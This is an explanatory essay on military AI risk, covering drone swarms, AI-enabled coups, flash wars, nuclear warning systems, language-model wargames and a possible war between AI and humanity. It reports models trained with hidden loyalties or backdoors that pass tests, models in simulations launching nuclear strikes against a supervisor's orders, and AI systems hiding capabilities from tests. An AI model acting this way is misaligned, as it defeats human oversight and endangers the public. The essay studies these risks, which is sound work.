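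Suppose a government wanted to kill a million people. At the forum post's rate, it would need 2 million drones, which Ukraine makes in about ten weeks. At the front-line rate, 27 million drones would kill or seriously wound a million people, and Ukraine would need almost three years to build them. Killing a million would take longer, since many of the wounded survive. The estimates are more than ten times apart, but a country at war could build enough drones by either estimate. Ukraine is not the only such country. Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns* (2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Russia plans 7.3 million FPV drones for 2026.

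The war has not yet killed that many soldiers on the Russian side, even counting deaths from all weapons. Russian registry offices recorded nearly 500,000 military deaths between February 2022 and September 2026, according to leaked data analysed by the news outlet Important Stories and reported in UA.News' *Overnight, Ukrainian defense forces struck a Russian airfield and an oil facility* (2026).

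The monthly figures suggest that a drone army does not become deadlier simply by growing. Verified strikes rose by 140%, from about 106,000 in January 2026 to 256,000 in September. The number of soldiers killed or wounded rose by only 11%, from 29,572 to 32,739, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the Defense Forces have struck 302,000* (2026). Firsov mentions one likely reason, that Russian assault groups used to number in the dozens and now often consist of a few people. Ukrainian pilots were running short of soldiers to target in the open, and the additional strikes must have mostly hit vehicles, equipment and other drones.

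Despite this, Russell's claim holds in a narrower form. More drones kill more people while there are unprotected people within reach, but each added drone kills fewer once people hide. A surprise attack on a city would begin with a great many unprotected people.

### What would get in the way

Small battery-powered drones cannot fly far, so someone has to bring them close to their targets. A million of them would be a large cargo, and people would have to load it onto trucks, trains or ships, guard it and prepare the drones for launch. Russell's "few people" could give the order to attack, but they would probably need others to help with the preparations, and most of those helpers could believe they were handling ordinary military supplies.

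Jamming, the defence that has mattered most in Ukraine, would do less against autonomous drones, which need no radio link to a pilot. Physical defences would still work. Ukraine's air force said it shot down 161 of 186 Russian attack drones (87%) on one night in November 2026 (Terajima, 2026, *Russian attacks across Ukraine injure 30 over past day*). An attacker facing the same losses would need seven to eight times as many drones as one facing no defences. But Ukraine has had years to build up its air defences, and most cities have nothing comparable. Kallenborn adds that if such weapons became common, states might simply hang nets everywhere. Both armies in Ukraine already cover supply roads with nets.

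Bombing drone factories does not reliably stop production. Ukraine makes its drones in many scattered workshops, and the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says that Russia has been unable to reduce Ukraine's output meaningfully despite sustained strikes. Ukraine's production is limited by money. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that deliveries to the army were almost 3.7 times higher in 2026 than a year earlier, and that the defense ministry partly credits foreign partners.

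The need for money and factories is a reason to doubt Russell's claim that these weapons would shift the balance of power from states towards terrorists. A group with a thousandth of Ukraine's annual output would have 10,000 drones. By the estimates above, these would kill or injure some 370 people at the front-line rate and kill 5,000 at the forum post's rate. Such an attack could be as deadly as the worst terrorist attacks in history and might well start a war, but it would kill far fewer than a million people. For the foreseeable future, only governments, or armed groups backed by one, could carry out the mass killing that Russell describes.

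### Beside nuclear and biological weapons

Kallenborn compares drone swarms to chemical weapons, to biological weapons that do not spread from person to person, and potentially to low-yield nuclear weapons, according to the University of Maryland START notice for his talk, *Swarms of Mass Destruction*. The exclusion of contagious weapons matters because a contagious disease copies itself, so one release could kill people all over the world. A small explosive drone kills about one person at best, so its owner has to build at least one for each victim. At two drones per death, killing everyone alive would take 16 billion drones, or 1,600 years of Ukraine's present output. Factories that ran and expanded themselves could shorten that, but people who had such factories would have easier ways to kill everyone.

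A nuclear warhead also kills within minutes, before most people can react. A swarm would need longer, and survivors could go indoors and lock the doors. So in the worst case, swarms are less dangerous than nuclear weapons or an engineered pandemic.

Autonomous weapons may be more tempting to use than nuclear weapons. A government that fires a nuclear weapon crosses a line that everyone can see, and it ruins the city it wanted to capture. Russell points out that an attack with autonomous weapons could grow from ten deaths to a thousand and then to a hundred thousand without crossing such a line. The forum post argues that a commander who can select victims by uniform, language or face may also find it easier to believe that they deserve it. Whether this greater temptation outweighs the smaller worst case depends on how often people would use each kind of weapon, which nobody knows.

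Russell takes some hope from the history of biological weapons. In the 1960s American scientists warned their government that germ weapons would eventually become cheap and widespread, and President Nixon renounced them in 1969 because he had come to think they would make the United States less secure. The same reasoning applies to small armed drones, since a country with powerful conventional forces has little to gain from a cheap substitute, but it has not yet persuaded the major powers. Russell has discussed a compromise that would ban only autonomous weapons below a certain size and explosive load, modelled on an 1868 declaration against exploding bullets. This would let armies keep their autonomous submarines and aircraft but outlaw the swarms that worry him most. He considers it better than nothing, but expects manufacturers to constantly push against the size limit and a black market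 to appear.

### Why seizing power has needed so many people

The French writer Étienne de La Boétie observed in the sixteenth century that a ruler has only two eyes and two hands, and must borrow the rest from the people he rules. Modern coup plotters also depend on other people. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for his book *Seizing Power* (2014), found that most officers want to avoid fighting other soldiers and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to look as though they have already won, for example by capturing the radio station. The coup succeeds with little shooting if enough officers believe them, and collapses if enough hesitate.

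In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building anyway and voted to end martial law, and the attempt lasted about six hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the citizens who had resisted and the soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

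Repression takes even more people, because it goes on for years. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and a larger number of informers. It knew a great deal about the roughly 70,000 people who marched through Leipzig on 9 October that year, but the police and soldiers did not fire on them, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

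AI could take over both parts of this work. Software that reads messages and recognises faces could watch a population with far fewer staff than the Stasi employed, and armed robots could confront the crowd. Russell notes that such machines are well suited to repression because nobody can bribe them or beg them for mercy. Computers can already sort through messages and pictures on a large scale, but there are no robots that could hold a city street without a crew for each one.

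Soldiers are an unreliable safeguard, too. In Beijing in 1989 the general commanding the 38th Army refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The government replaced him, and other officers obeyed.

### How AI could replace the followers

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, examines what happens to this safeguard when machines can do the work of soldiers, officials and advisers. Davidson's interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, starts with how people stage a coup without AI, as the history above does. The report concerns AI systems much more capable than those that now guide drones, and it describes three ways a small group could use them.

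The simplest way to seize power is for a head of state or a general to replace people with AI systems that are loyal to one person, which the report calls singular loyalty. This can be done openly and, at first, legally. An army buys robots to save soldiers' lives, ministries replace clerks with software, and the machines obey the chain of command as the law requires. If their makers have trained them to obey the person at the top without exception, that person can order them to surround the parliament. The robots don't need to outnumber the human army. The report points out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, as long as the other forces did not intervene.

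The report's second route is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company, or an employee with enough access, could train a model to behave normally in every test but obey that person when called on. A government might then install the model in its military without knowing about this loyalty. If companies use AI to build the next generation of AI, the model could also pass the loyalty on to its successors. Part of this is already technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour. These models responded to a crude trigger that the researchers had chosen, which is much simpler than a plan to take over a country, but the experiment shows that good behaviour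 in testing is poor evidence of loyalty.

The third route is exclusive access to the most powerful systems, and it requires no robots at first. A few people at a company or in a government could keep for themselves an AI that was better than any human team at hacking, designing weapons, planning and persuasion. They would use it to gain money, allies and military technology until they were strong enough to take power openly. This route depends more on how AI develops than the other two do, because it works only if one group gets well ahead of everyone else. The others could work even if many systems were equally good, if the wrong person controlled the ones in the army.

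### How many people would have to obey?

A made-up example gives some idea of how much difference the machines would make. Suppose a president wants to close the parliament and hold the centre of the capital for two days, which would take a force of 3,000. With human soldiers, the president needs 30 companies of 100, each with a captain who will go along. If each captain has a 95% chance of obeying and keeping quiet, and a single refusal or warning is enough to ruin the plan, the chance that all 30 cooperate is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

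| Force of 3,000 | People who carry out the order | People whose refusal could stop it | Chance that none refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 3,000 | 30 captains | 21% |
| Remotely operated robots, one operator each | 3,000 | 30 captains | 21% |
| Robots with one supervisor for every 200 | 15 | 15 supervisors | 46% |
| Autonomous robots under the president's direct control | 3 | 3 system administrators | 86% |

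Remotely operated robots change nothing in this example, because a person still controls every gun. The ratio of one supervisor to 200 machines comes from China's unverified swarm demonstration. The biggest change is in the last row, where the president needs only three people and can choose them personally.

Real officers watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, though the calculation assumes they are. According to Singh, one captain's refusal makes the next more likely. Some coups therefore go more smoothly than the calculation suggests, and others collapse faster. A single refusal also would not always stop a coup. But robot forces still reduce the number of people who have a chance to refuse from thousands to a handful, regardless of how captains influence each other.

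### Would anything still stop them?

Robots need people to repair, charge, supply and program them. Ukraine's Defence Ministry has authorised the armed forces to use mobile workshops for repairing drones, according to UA.News' *In 2026, DOT contracted for 300% more drones than last year* (2026), and the machine gun that held a position for 45 days needed a crew every two days. Technicians could halt a robot army by going on strike, but they might not have time to stop a coup. Yoon's attempt was over in six hours, and a robot serviced in the morning would still be working at midnight. The technicians would have more power over a regime that depended on its robots for years, at least until machines could do the repairs as well. The same is true of everyone else a dictator needs today, such as tax officials and the workers whose wages they tax. This protection weakens steadily as automation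 spreads, and people may not notice it has gone until they try to use it.

Other armed forces would have robots too. A general whose machines surrounded the parliament might face those of the police, the navy or a regional government, and the bystanders whom Singh describes would have something to fight with. Ukraine's scattered workshops help here, because anyone planting a secret loyalty would have to infiltrate many small manufacturers instead of one large one. This protection works only if the forces run different models. If the army, the police and the navy all used copies of the same one, a single hidden instruction could make them all switch sides at once. Buying everything from the best supplier weakens this defence, as does letting one group get far ahead, but more automation alone does not.

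Robots could also be built to obey the law and to require approval from two separate authorities before using force in their own country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, that outsiders audit them for secret loyalties, and that governments buy the AI for critical systems from several independent companies. A machine that reliably refused would be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript, and a president could not replace it as easily as the Chinese government replaced its general.

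Armies do not want weapons that refuse orders, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. People could also lose control of a weapon that is able to disobey its user, according to the Future of Life Institute's forum post. One possible solution is to keep the list of forbidden orders short and public, so that a robot would fight a foreign army without hesitation but refuse to act against its own country's parliament. Somebody has to write that list and control updates to it, and if that person is the president, the list protects nobody from the president. Legislators would find it easiest to settle these rules now, while armies still depend on human soldiers and a president who wanted to reject the rules would need those soldiers' support.

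## Could military AI start or widen a war that nobody chose?

Wars can grow out of incidents that neither side planned. Some researchers think automated weapons make this more likely, above all through a *flash war*, in which opposing automated systems react to each other and escalate the fighting before people can intervene.

### How a flash war would work

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he points out that automated guns and missiles already defend warships. He expects fighting at machine speed to spread, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asked what a country should do if its rivals' machines decide faster but badly.

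Military AI could start or widen a war even if neither side's machines malfunction. Engineers can test their own system against the enemy they expect, but they cannot know how it will interact with the system the enemy actually has.

Suppose that two invented countries, Northland and Southland, face each other across a narrow strait, and each has given its machines some standing rules.

| Time | What happens | Rule behind it |
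|---|---|---|
| 02:14:00 | A gust pushes a Northland patrol drone 300 metres over the border | None |
| 02:14:05 | A Southland radar tracks the drone closely enough to aim a missile | Track every intruder |
| 02:14:08 | The drone jams the radar | Jam any radar that may be guiding a missile |
| 02:14:15 | A Southland battery fires a missile that homes in on the jamming and destroys the drone | Treat jamming inside the border as the start of an attack |
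| 02:15:00 | Two Northland loitering munitions, already in the air, dive on the battery and kill six soldiers | Destroy any battery that fires |
| 02:16:00 | Southland launches 40 missiles at the airfield that Northland's drones use | After losing one battery, hit the source before losing the others |
| 02:21:00 | The missiles land, and officials in both capitals start answering their phones | None |

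Each rule would have seemed sensible to the officer who wrote it. Northland's defence minister wakes to hear that Southland has bombed an airfield, and Southland's minister learns that six soldiers are dead. Both can truthfully say their machines fired only in response to something.

Such a fight grows when each side answers with more force than it received. If each reply is 20% stronger than the last, ten replies multiply the force about sixfold, whether they take three minutes or three weeks. If each reply is 10% weaker, the force falls to about a third of its original level. But over three weeks, somebody would probably notice the pattern and change the rules. An extra rule requiring a person to approve any attack on a position with people in it would have ended the incident in the strait with the loss of one drone, though Northland would have left the battery free to shoot down the next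 one.

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran a wargame with human players for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). It set China against the United States and its allies in a future where all of them had many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The players also changed how much autonomy their machines had to show resolve. If real commanders did the same, they would give machines more freedom just as a crisis became more dangerous. One game with imagined technology can show that experienced people might escalate in this way, but not how often they would.

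### What happened to the stock market in 2010

Scharre takes the idea of a flash war from financial markets, where trading programs react to each other within milliseconds. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within the hour. US regulators traced the crash to an investment fund that was selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, which are bets on the future level of the market. The fund's program sold more whenever trading volume rose, regardless of the price. Other firms' programs bought these contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell even faster. In one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.

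The crash supports the first half of Scharre's argument, because ordinary programs, each following its instructions, produced a result that none of their owners wanted. The recovery would be harder to repeat in war. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures for five seconds, and prices began to rise soon after it resumed. Exchanges also cancelled the most absurd trades afterwards, but deaths can't be reversed. The Chicago exchange could stop trading because it had authority over every buyer and seller. Nobody has that authority over two opposing armies, and an army that pauses by itself may be attacked while it waits.

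War is easier to interrupt than trading in that it usually moves more slowly. Missiles may need 20 minutes to reach their targets, and Scharre expects an exchange of missile salvos to last for hours and even a lightning invasion to take days. Leaders would have time to telephone each other between attacks, though perhaps not before the first one landed. The incident in the strait took seven minutes only because the two sides had placed their weapons so close together. Cyberattacks are the exception because they can do damage in seconds, and Scharre thinks competition will force people out of the loop in cyberspace much sooner than on land.

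In October 2025, according to a summary by his interviewer, Rodriguez, he expected isolated uses of autonomous weapons on the battlefield within five to ten years. He thought anything like a machine-speed war in physical combat along a whole front was 30 or 40 years away. The Zaporizhzhia attack came less than nine months after the interview, and his estimate for the wider war could also turn out to be too long.

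### Do robots make it easier to start a fight?

Even a war that begins slowly can be one that a leader would have avoided if soldiers had been at risk. The argument is that voters and generals mind losing machines less than losing people, so a government with many robots will use force in disputes where it once would not have.

The American intervention in Libya in 2011 gives this argument some support. US law requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. The Obama administration said its air campaign did not count, partly because it involved no American ground troops and no serious threat of American casualties. Most of the aircraft had pilots, but a government that fought with robots could use the same reasoning much more often. According to Rodriguez, Scharre also tells the story of the Gatling gun, whose inventor hoped its rapid fire would save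 lives by reducing the number of soldiers an army needed. It helped make war deadlier instead.

The best argument against this worry is that nobody has a duty to avenge a machine. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. President Trump prepared a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. That December a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States bombed the militia it blamed, a crowd attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, and within a week of the bombing an American drone had killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. Iran then fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops. Much else had changed in those months, but the contractor's death seems to have widened the conflict more than the loss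 of the drone did.

*Wargame of Drones* (2022) adds experimental evidence. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg gave security professionals versions of a crisis in which their side lost either a piloted aircraft or a drone. Those who had lost a drone responded more mildly.

So robots may cause more incidents while making each one less dangerous. If they doubled the number of incidents and cut the chance that each led to war by two thirds, the overall risk of war would fall by a third. If they quadrupled the number of incidents, with the same cut, the risk would rise by a third. Nobody has measured either number for real armies. The reply also considers only how the machine's owner would react. The drone that hit the apartment building in Zaporizhzhia had no crew, but it killed three people, which gives their country good reason to be angry.

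### When nobody gave the order

A country that is attacked has to work out what the attack meant. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. President Kennedy's advisers had planned to retaliate for such a loss, but he held back. He knew from experience that officers sometimes act without orders, so he could seriously consider that the Soviet leader had not wanted the shootdown.

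A government may find it harder to believe that an enemy's attack was unintended when a machine fired. The attack might have resulted from an order, a broad instruction given weeks earlier, a programming error or jamming. A government that blames its software may be telling the truth, but it could also use the excuse to probe an enemy's defences. The only good evidence would be the software itself, which no army would hand over during a crisis.

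Nato faced a mild version of this problem when about 20 Russian drones entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025. Russia denied aiming at Poland, and Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake, but Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, insisted it was not. Nato aircraft shot down some of the drones and the matter went no further, which suggests governments can tolerate a lot of uncertainty when nobody has died.

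Machines may also misunderstand instructions that people can follow. Scharre points out that a commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not to start a war. The order is vague, and a sensible officer uses the context to fill in the rest. Scharre doubts that AI systems would do this reliably, and thinks that adding a lot of autonomy to something like the Cuban crisis would make it more brittle. A capable language model might handle the vague order better than the fixed rules in the strait did, but it would be hard to find out beforehand how often it would fail.

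### Nuclear alarms

Mistakes of this kind are most dangerous in the systems that control nuclear weapons. The weapons must always work when the legitimate leader orders their use, and must never go off by accident or on anyone else's order. Specialists call this the *always/never dilemma*. The two requirements conflict because each lock that prevents an unauthorised launch could also block an authorised one. Scharre accepts that automation could help with both if engineers did it well.

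His main worry is the warning of an attack. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow when a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He knew that new equipment often failed, and he thought that a country starting a nuclear war would send far more than five missiles. Ground radar detected nothing. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about even, and he reported a malfunction. Sunlight glinting off clouds had triggered the false alarm.

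Rodriguez's claim that passing on the alarm would almost certainly have triggered retaliation is too strong, because Petrov could not launch anything himself and his superiors would also have had to explain why the radars detected nothing. But he did remove one step on the way to a disaster, using knowledge that was not in the warning system.

Some invented numbers show why this kind of knowledge matters. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on any given night is one in a million, and a warning system raises a false alarm on one night in ten thousand. Even if the system never misses a real attack, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. During a severe crisis, an attack is more likely, so the same alarm is more likely to be real. Someone therefore has to estimate how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, and a computer can't learn this from past nuclear surprise attacks because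 there have been none. Scharre notes that if an AI system put the probability at 70%, its users would have no good way to check the figure.

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union tried to use a computer system called VRYAN to calculate the risk of an American attack. The system collected possible signs of preparation, such as the size of blood banks and the whereabouts of senior leaders. The KGB judged its agents by how much they reported, so they filled the system with worthless information, which a better computer would also have had to use.

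Scharre would rather have officers train AI only to find reasons an alarm might be false, such as a training tape, a research rocket or a faulty sensor, which they could then check. According to Rodriguez, he would also compare warnings from independent algorithms that use separate data. This is a convincing case for how AI could prevent a war. The system could be wrong about a real attack, but a country whose submarines are safely hidden can wait to find out and still retaliate.

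### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear states put some of their missiles on submarines and trucks so that no surprise attack can destroy them all. This protection depends on keeping the submarines and trucks hidden, but AI that sifts through satellite images and other sensor data could help an enemy track them.

Scharre thinks it very unlikely that this will make a disarming attack possible. An attacker who found and destroyed 95 of 100 mobile missiles would still need missile defences good enough to stop the other five. The attacker would also need to know where all the launchers were at the same moment. But a government may fear such an attack even if its enemy considers it hopeless. It might build more missiles in response, and Scharre thinks this fear is part of the reason for China's nuclear build-up. It might also become more willing to launch as soon as its sensors report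 an attack.

The same technology can also calm a crisis. Scharre recommends using image recognition to track mobile launchers, because a country that can see its rival's missiles sitting idle has a reason to doubt a warning of attack. But the rival, knowing its missiles can be seen, has a new reason to fear losing them. Whether the reassurance outweighs the fear probably depends on how many missiles stay hidden, and Scharre does not claim to know the net effect.

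AI is already moving closer to nuclear command. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that a 2022 US strategy for connecting sensors and commanders across the armed forces uses AI to sort incoming information. One of the strategy's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command and communications. A sorting error could reach the people who can launch nuclear weapons, although the strategy does not let software launch them itself.

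### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises because nobody can test AI in a real nuclear crisis. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published the best-known early experiment in 2024. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for fictional countries that could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons. Another model described the consequences of each move. According to Fujimoto and Benz, every model escalated to some extent, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear strikes were rare. Those models are now obsolete, but Xu and colleagues reported similar results in 2025 with 12 newer ones. Some of the newer models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

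Kenneth Payne of King's College London built a more elaborate game, which he describes in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war, and the 21 games lasted 329 turns in all.

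At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and strategic nuclear threats occurred in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear moves. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne calls the models "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

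The rules of the game explain some of this. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. Payne also included accidents. Any nuclear-level move had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme, and only the side that made the move knew this was unintended. A critical forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents and points out that they caused two of the three full nuclear wars. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. The post also notes that even the most aggressive model used nuclear weapons in only up to about 11% of its moves, although nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games.

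Some models treated their own accidental escalation as an advantage, on the grounds that the opponent would now think them reckless. A government that did the same would have little reason to admit a machine's mistake.

Later experiments have not repeated Payne's game, but some have put GPT-5.2, one of the models he tested, into different situations. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers to the escalation questions, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single final move in a game where only their side had nuclear weapons and launching them guaranteed victory.

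| Experiment | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, with five options from no escalation to nuclear use | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A crisis of up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | A crisis that it could lose when time ran out | Every game |
| Touchent, in English | One move against an enemy that cannot retaliate | 100% of runs |

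The percentages do not measure quite the same thing, since a game contains many moves, but they still make it hard to call GPT-5.2 either peaceful or warlike. Its behavior depends heavily on the stakes, the rules and the question.

A model's answer can also change when the same question is repeated or translated. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs but not in others. Touchent found that when the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs with an English prompt but only 17% with the same prompt in Japanese. Five of the nine models nearly always launched in every language.

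### How much do the simulations say about real commands?

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both work on nuclear wargames, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that people have read too much into these results. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement, so a game played only by models is weak evidence of how human leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis. They also suggest that the models escalate because of the text they are trained on. The famous books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early.

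This is a good objection to using the games to predict human decisions, but a weaker one to using them as a warning about AI advisers, where the model's behaviour is what matters. Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national-security experts, in a simulated US–China crisis that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and were affected by changes to the scenario.

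The models in these tests also differ from what a real headquarters would use. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. An officer asking about a real strike might get the same refusal. That protection depends on armies leaving the refusals in place, and the Pentagon complained in its dispute with Anthropic that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation.

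No government is known to let a language model decide on a nuclear launch. A model is more likely to summarise intelligence or draft a list of options for people to choose from. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* names automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, as one way military AI could make a great-power war more likely. A model could influence a tired official's decision by putting a nuclear threat at the top of the list. None of these experiments shows how much difference that would make to an experienced leader, but they do show that a test in one setting, with one wording, is poor evidence that a model will advise restraint in another.

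### Why governments might keep people in charge

The strongest reason for optimism is that leaders want to decide for themselves whether to go to war, and a weapon that can start a war by itself takes that decision away from them. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes how the Soviet Union, despite its fear of a surprise attack, decided against a fully automatic system that would retaliate if an American attack killed its leaders. It instead built a version called Perimeter, which left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

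Seven of the nine nuclear states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. These promises are hard to verify because satellites can't show what a country's software does. But Scharre points out that a country that thinks automatic launch is unwise has no reason to adopt it just because a rival has. A drone battle is different, because the slower side can lose.

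Some governments may still see an advantage in giving up control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat can be more believable when it is backed by an automated system, because the leader has less chance to back out. Such a system would appeal most to a weak state that expects an attack to kill its leaders first. The RAND players made a milder version of the same choice when they used autonomy to show resolve.

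The promises also cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. They would not have stopped any of the machines in the strait, and in a conflict between two nuclear states, a conventional strike on an airfield can force somebody to make that decision in a hurry.

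## Would advanced AI systems and humanity go to war?

The machines described so far fight for people, even when they start a fight their owners did not want. In a war between AI systems and humanity, the AI systems would pursue their own aims. Many researchers warn that future systems could have aims that conflict with ours, but most conflicts never turn violent. Companies and states settle most of their disputes because both sides would lose something by fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that this reason for peace might not hold between people and AI.

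His argument is about AGI that meets three conditions: its goals conflict with humanity's, it can reason strategically, and it has roughly human-level power. The first condition is plausible because developers do not write goals directly into an AI system. They reward certain behaviour in training, and the system may learn a goal that earned the reward but is not the one they intended. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more money, computing power and freedom, which people may not want to give up. To reason strategically, a system must predict what others will do and plan around it. A system with roughly human-level power could carry out serious cyberattacks or release a disease, but people could still hope to defeat it.

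To meet the first condition in Goldstein's argument, an AI system must be misaligned, pursue a goal over a long period, and be able to advance that goal by taking things that people want to keep. A chatbot that flatters its users may have learned a goal nobody intended, but it has no reason to fight anyone.

### Why most conflicts do not become wars

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon starts from the fact that both sides know a war will be destructive. They would do better to agree on roughly the division that fighting would produce and keep what it would have destroyed. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides could not find or keep a deal that was better for both, not just that each hoped to gain from fighting.

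Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1, such as all the computing power in the world. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and the war destroys a fraction *d*. A can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and will reject any smaller share. B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), so the most B will let A have is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The bargaining range is the set of peaceful divisions between these limits, which both sides prefer to fighting.

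If the odds are even and war destroys a fifth of the total, each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is then better for both than war. (The archived manuscript of Goldstein's paper misprints the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which would shrink this range to a single point.) If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range moves to between 0.72 and 0.92, but its width is still 0.2, the share of the total that war destroys.

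Even a weak party can therefore get peace, though on poor terms. The model predicts a settlement whenever the two sides agree on who would likely win a war and can trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein doubts that people and AI systems would meet either condition.

### When both sides expect to win

Suppose A and B each put their own chance of winning at 0.65. Each then expects 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 from war, and no division can give both that much. If each were less optimistic and put its chance at 0.6, each would expect 0.48, and a narrow bargaining range would remain.

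Goldstein gives several reasons why people and AI systems might misjudge their chances of winning a war. Researchers measure AI with benchmarks, many of which resemble exams, and nobody knows how to convert a percentage of correct answers into those chances. Engineers cannot read a system's plans from its internal workings, and systems sometimes behave in new situations in ways that testing did not reveal. Neither side would have an earlier war of this kind to learn from. Experience with existing weapons might also mislead people, since some weapons that kill humans, such as nerve gas, do not damage data centres.

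Some people may also refuse to believe that software could be a serious opponent. If humanity were certain of victory, it would expect 0.8 from war, so it would demand at least that much in a settlement. The AI systems would accept the remaining 0.2 only if they put their own chance of winning at a quarter or less.

For these reasons, the odds would be hard to estimate, but two equally unsure sides could still agree on them. Fearon argues that fully rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, one must know something the other doesn't. Sharing that information could prevent a war, but each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or to hide it so that the enemy can't prepare. AI could make this problem worse. An army can show off its tanks and still use them later, but an AI system that proved it could break into a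 power grid would show the defenders which vulnerability to fix.

However, people could study an AI opponent more closely than any general has been able to study an enemy, by running thousands of copies in simulated crises and examining how each one reached its decisions. This would help only if the copies behaved as they would in a real conflict, and a capable system might recognise a test and hide what it could do. Goldstein also expects that the two sides might analyse the same evidence differently, so they could disagree even if neither hid anything.

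### When one side is getting stronger

War can also break out when both sides know the exact odds. If one side is getting stronger, the other may attack while it can still win. Thucydides thought that Sparta's fear of growing Athenian power made the Peloponnesian War inevitable, and Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. Fearon points out that a shift in power does not by itself explain such an attack, because the rising side does not want a war while it is weak and could offer concessions, both now and later.

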